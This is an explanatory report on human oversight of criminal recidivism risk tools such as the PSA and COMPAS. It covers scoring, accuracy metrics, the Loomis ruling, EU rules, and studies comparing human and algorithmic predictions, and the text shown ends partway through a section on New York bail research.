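# Human oversight of recidivism risk assessment tools: what it requires and whether it improves decisions and trust

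## What are recidivism risk tools, and where does a person enter the decision?

A recidivism risk assessment tool uses statistics to turn facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a score for how likely that person is to reoffend or miss court. Judges consult these scores when deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial and, in some places, when sentencing. Probation officers use them to decide how closely to supervise people, and parole boards use them to help decide whom to release from prison early.

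American agencies began using actuarial instruments, which are built from the recorded outcomes of past cases, for post-conviction supervision in 1923, according to *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2018). Pretrial tools spread later and faster. By 2019, close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one, according to a survey cited in a research summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2023), a programme that helps courts adopt such tools.

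Most of these tools are sums that could be done on paper, although people often call them artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, that most instruments now in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working system, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that used advanced machine learning, in which a computer searches for the best-fitting formula itself. One possible reason is that machine learning is useful when data contain complicated patterns, whereas these tools use a few simple inputs such as age, criminal record, pending charges and employment.

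### Four tools

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used at the pretrial stage. Its developers drew on 750,000 past cases and tested it on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*. It uses nine facts from official records: the person's age at arrest, whether the present charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It produces two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

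COMPAS is a commercial product of equivant, formerly Northpointe, which sells modules for every stage from pretrial release to parole. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, only six of the 137 questionnaire inputs that critics have cited feed the risk score; nearly all the rest describe needs, such as housing or drug treatment. COMPAS reports risk as a decile, which ranks a person against a comparison group. Under Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a 4 means that about 60% of the group look riskier and about 30% look less risky. Staff normally read 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank, an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, and the same answers can produce a different decile if an agency picks a different comparison group.

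COMPAS results can also look wrong to an officer who knows the file. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence, the first at 33. He scores 3 for risk of violent reoffending because age weighs heavily in the formula. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

Officers use the Level of Service family of tools mainly for sentencing, probation and parole. According to the University of Cincinnati's overview, the older LSI-R has 54 items, which the developers refined into 43 for the newer LS/CMI. The tool requires an interview, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* estimates at 20 to 30 minutes, with questions on topics including criminal history, work, family, friends, leisure and attitudes. A parole board may then convert the total score into points of its own. Under the West Virginia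 Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024), for example, members assign from 0 points for a total of 4 or less to 5 points for a total of 30 or more, and the form lists these beside points for the severity of the offence.

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to plan supervision. It has 25 scored items, which officers complete from files and an interview. The tool sorts people into four levels of general risk and three categories of risk of violence. In the samples that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts used to build it, at least 85% of people fell into the two lowest levels and about 1% into the highest. The office has not fully examined the tool's use for sentencing.

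### From a criminal record to a ruling

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22. Police arrest him for stealing a car. He has a drug possession charge awaiting trial and one misdemeanour conviction for shoplifting. Eight months ago he missed a hearing, so the court issued a warrant. He has never served a sentence or been charged with a violent offence. Under the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he scores as follows.

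| Fact on record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The scores do not come with a recommendation. Each jurisdiction is supposed to write its own grid that matches every pair of scores to a release level, which this report calls the recommendation. A sample from California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, places a 4 and a 5 at Level 2, which means court date reminders, phone check-ins and any conditions specific to the case. At Level 1 Daniel would have no check-ins, and at Level 3 he would also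 have a monthly office visit. Such a grid does not include detention. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a judge uses the grid only after applying the law and deciding to release the person.

People have already shaped Daniel's result by this point. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff drew up the grid, and a staff member then looked up the nine facts, which takes judgement. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a charge in a deferred prosecution programme as pending, but not a case diverted before any charge reached the court. If Daniel's drug case had been diverted that early, his score would fall by three points on the new-arrest scale and one on each of the others, and he would drop to Level 1. Data entry is therefore an oversight point, a step at which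 a named person can check or change the result, although it looks like clerical work.

People may question the data that go into a risk score and the action that follows it, but they may not change the calculation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) strictly forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, and its implementation guidance also forbids local policies that let anyone override the score itself.

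The officer then prepares a report for the judge, which must show all nine factors and the three scores. The officer can also include the level from the grid and facts that the scores leave out. Suppose Daniel explains that he was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing. Staff must still count the absence because the PSA uses only official records, but the scoring manual allows them to tell the judge about his explanation. Without that one absence, Daniel would score 3 and 4, and the grid would put him at Level 1. His hospital stay is private information, a fact that the human decision-maker can see and the tool does not use.

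The judge makes the ruling, and is also meant to weigh the seriousness of the charge, any information from the prosecution, the defence and victims, and the defendant's work, family and housing. If the judge accepts the hospital story and sets Level 1 conditions, that is an override, meaning a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or risk level. This override is lenient because the result is milder than the recommendation. If the judge instead ordered Level 3 out of concern about the car theft, that would be a harsh override.

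At a later stage, in federal probation, an officer who thinks a person's PCRA risk level is wrong may change it with a supervisor's approval. The federal rules allow a policy override for four groups: sex offenders, persistently violent offenders, people with severe mental illness, and young offenders with long records. The officer must still believe that the score does not fit the person. Any other change is a discretionary override and needs a comprehensive written justification. Because only overrides require approval, an officer can accept a mistaken score without a supervisor's approval.

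Tool makers disagree about how far to accept departures from a tool's result. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* says to expect staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override it in those cases and record the reason. The PSA's sponsors are more cautious, and their guidance is mixed. The guide to the grid accepts that a jurisdiction may advise judges to consider a higher release level for some serious violent charges, since a person with no record who faces such a charge would score very low. But the implementation guide warns against "bump-ups", which are rules that artificially raise scores or release levels.

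### How accurate is a score?

Suppose a tool sorts 100 people into three risk levels before a court releases them, and 30 of them reoffend. The numbers are invented, but the rates are close to those that New York State's criminal justice agency (DCJS) found for COMPAS among people on probation, where 16.9% of low-risk, 32.7% of medium-risk and 53.8% of high-risk cases led to a new arrest.

| Risk level | People | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Share who reoffend |
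|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| High | 20 | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

To act on these levels, somebody has to choose a cutoff. If the court treats only the high group as likely to reoffend, there are 9 false positives (people treated as likely to reoffend who would not have) and 19 false negatives (people treated as safe who do reoffend). If it lowers the cutoff to include the medium group, false negatives fall to 9 and false positives rise to 29. Statistics alone cannot determine which cutoff is better, because that depends on how bad it is to restrict a harmless person compared with missing a dangerous one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice normative.

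The misclassification rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong in either direction. It is 28% with the higher cutoff and 38% with the lower. A court that ignored the tool and treated nobody as a risk would be wrong in 30% of cases, only 2 percentage points more than with the higher cutoff. An accuracy figure alone therefore gives little idea of how useful a tool is, especially when few people reoffend.

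Researchers mostly report the AUC instead, which needs no cutoff. If one person is drawn at random from the 30 who reoffended and one from the 70 who did not, the AUC is the probability that the reoffender has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC for the table above is 0.67, which is typical. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. It described the tools' predictive validity as "good to excellent". That is somewhat generous, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts makes a fair comparison with medicine: the standard risk factors for a heart attack together reach 0.74 to 0.77.

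An AUC of 0.67 means that the tool would rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 67% of the time, not that it is right about 67% of people. A judge never has to choose between such a pair and is instead deciding about one person, Daniel. The Calaveras grid gives people with his score of 5 a 55% likelihood of staying free of arrest, but the score cannot show whether he will be arrested. The gap between ranking people well and predicting what one person will do is wider for rarer outcomes, such as violent crime. When the news organisation ProPublica checked COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2016, only 20% of the people the tool had predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

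For a single decision, calibration matters more than ranking. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about a third of people with a predicted risk of 33% reoffend. The New York study found expected and actual rates close together, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration at all. A tool can rank people just as well in a new county and still overstate everybody's risk there. Any calibration check is also limited to people whom a court released.

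### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The judge in Daniel's case is a human in the loop, because no condition takes effect until the judge has approved, changed or rejected the recommendation. A human on the loop monitors many decisions and steps in where something seems wrong, while most cases go through without a second look. An example is a probation manager who reads the reasons officers have logged in COMPAS for overriding the tool, looking for a unit that overrides it unusually often.

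A person over the loop examines the system as a whole. For the PSA, this means that reviewers rescore cases and compare the results, outside auditors do the same with a random selection, and researchers test every one to three years whether the scores still predict well locally. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research recommends all of these, along with regular publication of outcomes. An audit could reveal that staff across a county misread deferred prosecutions, or that people who score a 5 there do much better than the grid implies. A judge could not easily spot either error from one file. However, an audit would come too late to change Daniel's conditions, and only someone who looks at his case before the ruling can take his hospital stay into account.

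## Why do laws and guidelines ask for human oversight, and what exactly do they ask for?

The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* makes the usual recommendation that judges keep the power to overrule a risk assessment tool, because an unusual fact can always make one person more or less likely to offend than the score implies. Its author, Alex Chohlas-Wood, who helped design algorithms for New York's police and San Francisco's district attorney, accepts that this discretion "may reduce accuracy and consistency". As a compromise, Chohlas-Wood suggests requiring judges to write a detailed explanation whenever they depart from a recommendation, which should discourage arbitrary overrides.

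Because the compromise requires an explanation only for overrides, a judge who agrees with the tool has less work to do than one who disagrees, even when the score is wrong. Chohlas-Wood does not discuss this drawback. The federal probation rules on overrides create the same incentive to agree with the tool.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, took a stricter position in a 2019 report on American tools. It concluded that courts should never detain anyone based on a tool alone, and that detention requires a prompt individual hearing. However, it thought that automatic release might be reasonable, given how many people the United States imprisons. The report set out ten requirements for any use of the tools, and Alice Xiang of the Partnership told VentureBeat that no tool then available met them.

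Five years later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) recommended keeping "humans in the loop" by having a person review any output for accuracy and not basing a high-impact decision, such as the length of a sentence, solely on an output. President Biden had commissioned the report through an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The report's advice never bound state courts, which handle most American criminal cases.

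All three also make demands of the people who build the tools.

| Source | Developers should | Courts and agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Explain how the tool works; check whether the outcome it predicts reflects biased policing; estimate how far help such as text reminders would lower the risk | Let judges overrule the tool; require reasons for departures; monitor how judges use scores |
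| Partnership on AI | Give separate scores for missing court and rearrest; show how uncertain each prediction is; open the data and model to researchers | Train everyone who uses scores; let defendants contest them; commission independent audits |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Use local data where there is enough; compare the tool with human predictions or an older tool before launch; submit to an independent review | Tell people about the tool and let them correct errors; specify which decisions need extra human review; refuse tools that trade secrets keep from the public |

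Many of the demands on developers exist because a judge cannot review a score without understanding it. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a federal pretrial tool with five risk levels. Only 35% of the people in the top level missed court or were rearrested, but a judge might assume that the level means a chance of at least 80%. A single percentage can also mislead, because a tool might put someone's risk at 60% when the data show only that it lies between 30% and 90%.

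The Justice Department acknowledged that research on the tools' effects was limited. It called for studies of automation bias, of why officials override recommendations, and of whether decisions become more accurate. Its case for human review therefore rested more on legal principle than on proof that the review works.

### What the Loomis ruling requires

The best-known American ruling on these tools is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

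Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the formula because the company treated it as a trade secret, that a score built from data about groups denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use a score.

Judges may use COMPAS to help find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to assess whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. These limits are hard to apply because a judge who finds an offender too risky for supervision has often, in effect, already decided on prison.

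The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, even when the judge agrees with the score. Following the tool therefore takes some work too, unlike under the Brookings proposal.

In addition, any presentence report (the background report a judge receives before sentencing) that includes a COMPAS score must state the limits above and give five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
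- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
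- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to revise this list as evidence came in. For example, if someone completed a Wisconsin study, officials could drop that warning or report the result.

The Partnership on AI called the warnings an important first step but insufficient. Judges may stop noticing a long disclaimer that appears at the front of every report, and the disclaimer does little to help them interpret a score. For example, a judge who reads that some studies suggest racial bias still does not know whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much.

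Loomis's own case also suggests that a judge can quite easily satisfy the duty to give independent reasons. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", although the judge had cited it in court as a reason for refusing probation. The conclusion may well be right, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can easily check a judge's account of what they would have done without a score they had already seen.

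### How a human assessment can make a banned tool legal

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A member state can authorise such decisions by law, but it must then provide safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, as long as a computer processes the data.

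Most uses of risk tools easily comply with Article 11 because a judge or officer makes the final decision. But the article does not specify how much thought that person has to give a case before the decision stops being "solely" automated. If the judge in Daniel's case approved every recommendation within seconds, a defence lawyer could argue that the decisions were still solely automated.

The AI Act, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex lists as in force, adds rules for the tools themselves. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of their personal data, for example to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples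 of such characteristics.

The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

Suppose police run a program on everyone in a town, and it flags Anna as a likely burglar because of her address, debts and car. The Act bans this. But if a detective had already found Anna's fingerprints in a burgled house, using the same program to help assess whether she took part could fall within the exception, because the detective would have evidence and would be making their own assessment. A detective who merely approved the program's list of names would not make it legal, because no independent facts would support it.

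The exception fits reoffending tools less well, because it concerns involvement in an actual crime and these tools forecast future ones. They avoid the ban mainly because they do not rely solely on profiling. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, such as prisons and probation services. Annex III separately covers AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law. Daniel's score draws on convictions and missed hearings, and a judge weighs it against other evidence. In the EU, a score like his would probably be legal but high-risk. An agency that relied on the score alone would have a much weaker case that its use was legal.

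Under Article 14, responsibility for oversight starts with the developers of high-risk systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires that these people be able to override the output, but it sets no standard for how often their overrides should be right.

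The Act may not cover the simplest tools. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and an agency could argue that this exclusion applies to a table of points like the PSA's. The US Justice Department took the opposite approach in its report, where no system is too simple to count as AI.

### Which duties apply now?

The European ban already applies, but the detailed oversight duties do not.

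| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loomis limits and warnings | Apply in Wisconsin only |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Has applied through national laws since May 2018 |
| AI Act, ban on predictions based solely on profiling | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, oversight duties for new reoffending tools | Will apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
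| AI Act, oversight duties for tools already in use by then | Will apply once someone significantly changes the design; public authorities' tools must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted it the following July in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Their main stated reasons were that the technical standards developers need and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the affected uses. A probation service that installs a reoffending tool today therefore has no duty under Article 14 for another year, and it may have until 2030 if it never substantially redesigns the tool.

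Lawmakers also weakened a training duty that was already in force. Organisations that use AI previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The change could affect oversight, because an officer who does not know what a decile means is unlikely to notice when one is misleading.

### Four reasons for involving a person

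The rules and guidelines draw on four reasons for human oversight: catching errors, adding facts that the tool lacks, keeping someone accountable, and treating the person being assessed as an individual. Evidence that overrides make decisions less accurate would undermine some of these reasons but not others.

The simplest reason for human oversight is to catch errors. Loomis's COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that gave him 12 earlier arrests, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that he could check them. Researchers could test whether officers catch errors in such answers by planting mistakes in some files. Officers should correct the false entries much more often than they alter true ones. If they accept wrong scores as readily as right ones, or introduce as many mistakes as they remove, this reason fails. The second outcome is realistic. The Partnership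 on AI cites research on "criteria tinkering", in which court clerks change the inputs until the tool gives the score they think a defendant should have. If overrides did not improve accuracy, it could still be worth having someone check the nine facts in Daniel's PSA, but catching errors would not be a reason to let a judge depart from a score that staff had calculated correctly.

A person can also consider information the tool lacks, such as Daniel's hospital stay. Chohlas-Wood relies on this argument, and so did the Wisconsin court when it noted that COMPAS can miss mitigating or aggravating circumstances. If the argument is right, people whom judges treat leniently because of such facts should miss court or reoffend less often than other people with the same score. If they don't, the extra facts aren't helping judges predict. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what detained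 people would have done if released.

This reason mostly fails if overrides do not improve accuracy, but some facts matter for purposes other than prediction. The Wisconsin court noted that sentencing also serves to punish and deter, and that COMPAS was not designed for those goals. A judge who shortens a sentence because the crime was minor is not disputing the forecast. A study that measured only reoffending could count this as a bad override even though the judge did nothing wrong.

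Judges can be held accountable for decisions even if they predict no better than a tool. A person who loses their liberty can demand reasons from a judge and appeal. The Justice Department also argued that the law gives judges, officers and prosecutors roles that AI cannot take over. Researchers can check whether oversight delivers accountability by reading a sample of rulings to see whether the reasons fit the particular case, and by looking for appeals in which a court overturned a decision because the judge had relied too heavily on a score. If the reasons are boilerplate, or if officials blame the tool for unpopular decisions while its makers blame the officials, then nobody is answering for the result. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, argues that such policies can make this problem worse. But if the reasons are genuine and appeals work, accountability would justify keeping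 a judge in charge even if the judge's overrides were no more accurate than the tool.

Treating the person as an individual is partly a moral demand, so evidence cannot fully settle it. The Partnership on AI questions whether courts should ever decide someone's liberty using data about other people. Wisconsin's corrections department gives an example of why this seems unfair. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never been violent. Chohlas-Wood reasonably replies that judges also predict from their experience of similar people, so replacing a score with a judge's hunch does not make the prediction any more individual.

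A hearing can still give Daniel a chance to explain himself to someone who can act on what he says. Observers could record how often defendants see their scores, correct them or offer an explanation, and whether judges ever change a decision in response. If hearings last two minutes and nothing a defendant says makes a difference, the defendant is not receiving individual treatment, however accurate the outcome. If judges do listen and respond, individual treatment remains a reason for human oversight even when their overrides make predictions slightly worse. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much additional crime or needless detention to accept in exchange.

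## Who predicts reoffending better, people or tools, and why is it hard to tell?

A person who reviews a risk score can make the prediction more accurate only by knowing or noticing something that the tool misses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this as a simple model. The tool and the judge both use recorded facts (X), such as age and earlier convictions. The judge may also have private information (U), such as Daniel's hospital stay or a defendant's gang tattoo. The judge also picks up noise (ε), which stands out but predicts little or nothing, such as a defendant's manner in court or the judge's tiredness.

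In symbols, the tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are how each turns information into a forecast. Because f is a fixed formula, the same facts always produce the same score. A judge's g may change from day to day and may leave out much of X. Judges say they consider many factors when setting bail, but Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

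A judge and a tool together can make fewer errors than either alone if the judge relies on the tool to weigh the recorded facts and overrides it only where information the tool lacks outweighs the noise in the judge's own judgment. Suppose a tool makes recommendations for 100 people and is wrong about 30 of them, and a judge overrides 20. If the tool was wrong in 12 of those 20 cases, the judge corrects 12 errors and introduces 8, so the total falls from 30 to 26. Together they make fewer errors than the tool alone, and also fewer than the judge alone if the judge would have made more than 26 without the tool.

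If the judge overrode 20 cases at random, the tool would be wrong in about 6 of them. The judge would correct those 6 errors but introduce 14 new ones, raising the total from 30 to 38. If every error counts equally, overrides reduce total errors only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge picks.

### What counts as a correct decision?

That arithmetic assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. The simplest way is to look at the outcome. Releasing someone was correct if they came back to court and stayed out of trouble, and detaining them was correct if they would have missed court or got into trouble. But this makes a judge's record depend partly on luck. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10% chance of missing court, one of them will probably miss it, even if every release was sensible.

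It is fairer to judge a decision by whether it suited the risk at the time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a consensus that courts should avoid detaining people before trial unless the risks of release are sufficiently high, because they have not yet been found guilty. This consensus does not specify how high the risks must be, so two judges with identical forecasts could reasonably disagree about whether to detain someone.

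Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by examining how a judge ranks defendants by risk. If a judge detains one defendant and releases a riskier one, and nothing else explains the difference, the judge has made a mistake whatever the cutoff.

All of these standards also depend on how officials record outcomes. The police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on police resources. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies that use missed hearings as the outcome.

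### Nobody sees what detained people would have done

Researchers can observe conduct after release only for people a court released, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants with identical recorded facts, so a tool would give them all the same score. The judge releases 70, of whom 14 miss court, and detains the other 30. Whether the judge's choices improved on the tool's depends on what the 30 detained people would have done, and the court's records fit at least three explanations.

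| What guided the judge's choice of whom to detain | Released people who missed court | Detained people who would have missed court | People detained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to risk | 14 of 70 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 24 |
| Useful private information | 14 of 70 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 |
| Misleading noise | 14 of 70 (20%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 27 |

The records contain only the figures for released people, which are the same in every row.

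One shortcut is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) did this when they simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool's advice to keep certain offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The shortcut assumes that judges' private information does not help predict reoffending. If the judges had noticed warning signs that the score missed in the people they imprisoned, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation suggests. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates of this kind "may be badly biased" because judges probably use information that nobody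 records.

Quasi-random assignment, in which a court allocates cases to judges by rota or shift, offers a better method. Suppose a more lenient judge at the same court has 100 comparable defendants and releases 90, of whom 24 miss court. If the judge had released all 100, between 24 and 34 would have missed court, depending on how many of the ten detained defendants would have done so. The stricter judge has a similar caseload, and 14 of the 70 people that judge released missed court. Between 10 and 20 of the 30 people the stricter judge detained would therefore have missed court if released.

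This range includes 18, the figure that useful private information would give, but excludes 6 and 3, the figures that the other two explanations would give. Real caseloads match only roughly, so researchers need many cases to draw such a conclusion. The range also stays wide if even the most lenient judge detains many people.

### Judges may not be trying only to predict

Even if researchers knew what every detained person would have done if released, they could still mistake a judge's other aims for a bad forecast. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worst at sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence. Bail decisions are narrower, but a judge might still release a fairly risky defendant who has a job, reasoning that detention would do that person more harm.

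Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, showed what researchers must assume to conclude that a judge predicted badly. If every fact about a defendant might affect what the judge values, or if detained people might have behaved in any way if released, any set of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction. Researchers therefore need some limit on how detained people could have behaved, which quasi-random assignment can provide. They must also assume that some facts matter to the judge only as signs of risk.

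Earlier missed hearings are a natural choice for such a fact, but the assumption could be wrong. A judge may detain someone with several missed hearings to penalise them for wasting the court's time, without expecting another absence.

### Experiments with members of the public

Experiments can avoid both problems by asking people only for a prediction and using old cases whose outcomes are known. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran the best-known one in 2018. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each person's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. They then showed 50 descriptions to each of 400 people recruited online and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to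 Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited this result to argue that statistical tools are no more accurate than ordinary people.

However, the participants learned after each prediction whether it was correct, feedback that judges rarely get. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested how much this feedback mattered. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, chose at random who would receive feedback, and paid bonuses for accuracy. They also asked some participants to predict arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer among the same defendants. For comparison, they built their own statistical model from the facts that participants saw.

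| Share of predictions that were correct | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | New violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

For new arrests of any kind, the replication produced almost the same result as the original experiment, and feedback made little difference. For violent arrests, participants without feedback did far worse than if they had predicted that nobody would be arrested. They expected much more violence than there was, even though Lin and colleagues repeatedly told them how rare it was. Feedback mostly corrected this overestimate by letting participants experience the low rate. This matters for courts because judges get little feedback on violent reoffending,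 which is probably the outcome they fear most.

COMPAS predicted violent crime no better than a rule that nobody is dangerous, so the violent-crime figures do not show that it is good at identifying dangerous people. It is more useful to compare how well people and tools rank offenders by risk. Lin and colleagues did this for two other groups of offenders, whom officers had assessed with the LSI-R. Some participants read only a few facts about each person, while others read about ten risk factors, including work, friends and drinking.

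Participants ranked people about as well as the tools did when given only a few facts, but less well than the tools when given more information. In one of the groups, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those people, compared with about 50% for a half chosen at random, 74% for the riskiest half according to the LSI-R, and 80% according to the researchers' own model. The gap was smaller in the other group, where participants, the LSI-R and the model scored 57%, 62% and 66%. Participants performed about equally well with or without the extra facts, while the model made better use of them. A judge with a thick case file is more like the participants who had more information.

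Neither experiment closely resembles a courtroom. The participants were not judges, could not question anyone and had only a bonus payment at stake. Dressel and Farid also measured ranking by pooling the answers of everyone who read a case. A crowd often does better than its average member, but a bail judge normally decides alone.

It is unclear whether the artificial setting favors people or tools. The descriptions contained only relevant facts in a consistent format, without the distractions of a hearing, so real judges might do worse. But the descriptions also contained no private information. In the terms of the model, the experiments compared f(X) with something close to g(X), so they could not test whether facts like Daniel's hospital stay help people to predict.

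### Professionals' judgements of risk

For a long time, the evidence on professionals was weaker than it looked. Earlier systematic reviews had concluded that structured assessments were better than unstructured judgement, in which an assessor weighs whatever seems relevant. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined those reviews and found that none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgements. Two-thirds of the studies in the reviews dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many also used legal decisions as a stand-in for people's predictions, so the problem of competing aims applies to them too.

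Viljoen and her colleagues then carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, of studies that directly compared tools with people. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) draws 169 separate results from 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than people did. This held after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias in the studies, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending.

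This is the broadest evidence that tools predict reoffending better than people. Competing aims are also less of a problem here, because the studies compared judgements of risk rather than decisions about liberty. Assessors using unstructured judgement can draw on private information, so the tools' lead suggests that noise and inconsistency usually reduce people's accuracy more than that information improves it. But a statistically significant lead can still be small, and an average over 31 studies could hide some assessors who do better than the tool. A ruling also depends on more than a judgement of risk.

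### Judges' decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues compared actual bail decisions in New York City with those a machine learning algorithm would have made. Judges there were legally required to consider only risk when setting bail, which limits the problem of competing aims. The researchers also checked that their results held if judges gave weight to a defendant's job or marriage. They used the quasi-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what detained people would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges would have detained, they repeated the analysis under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

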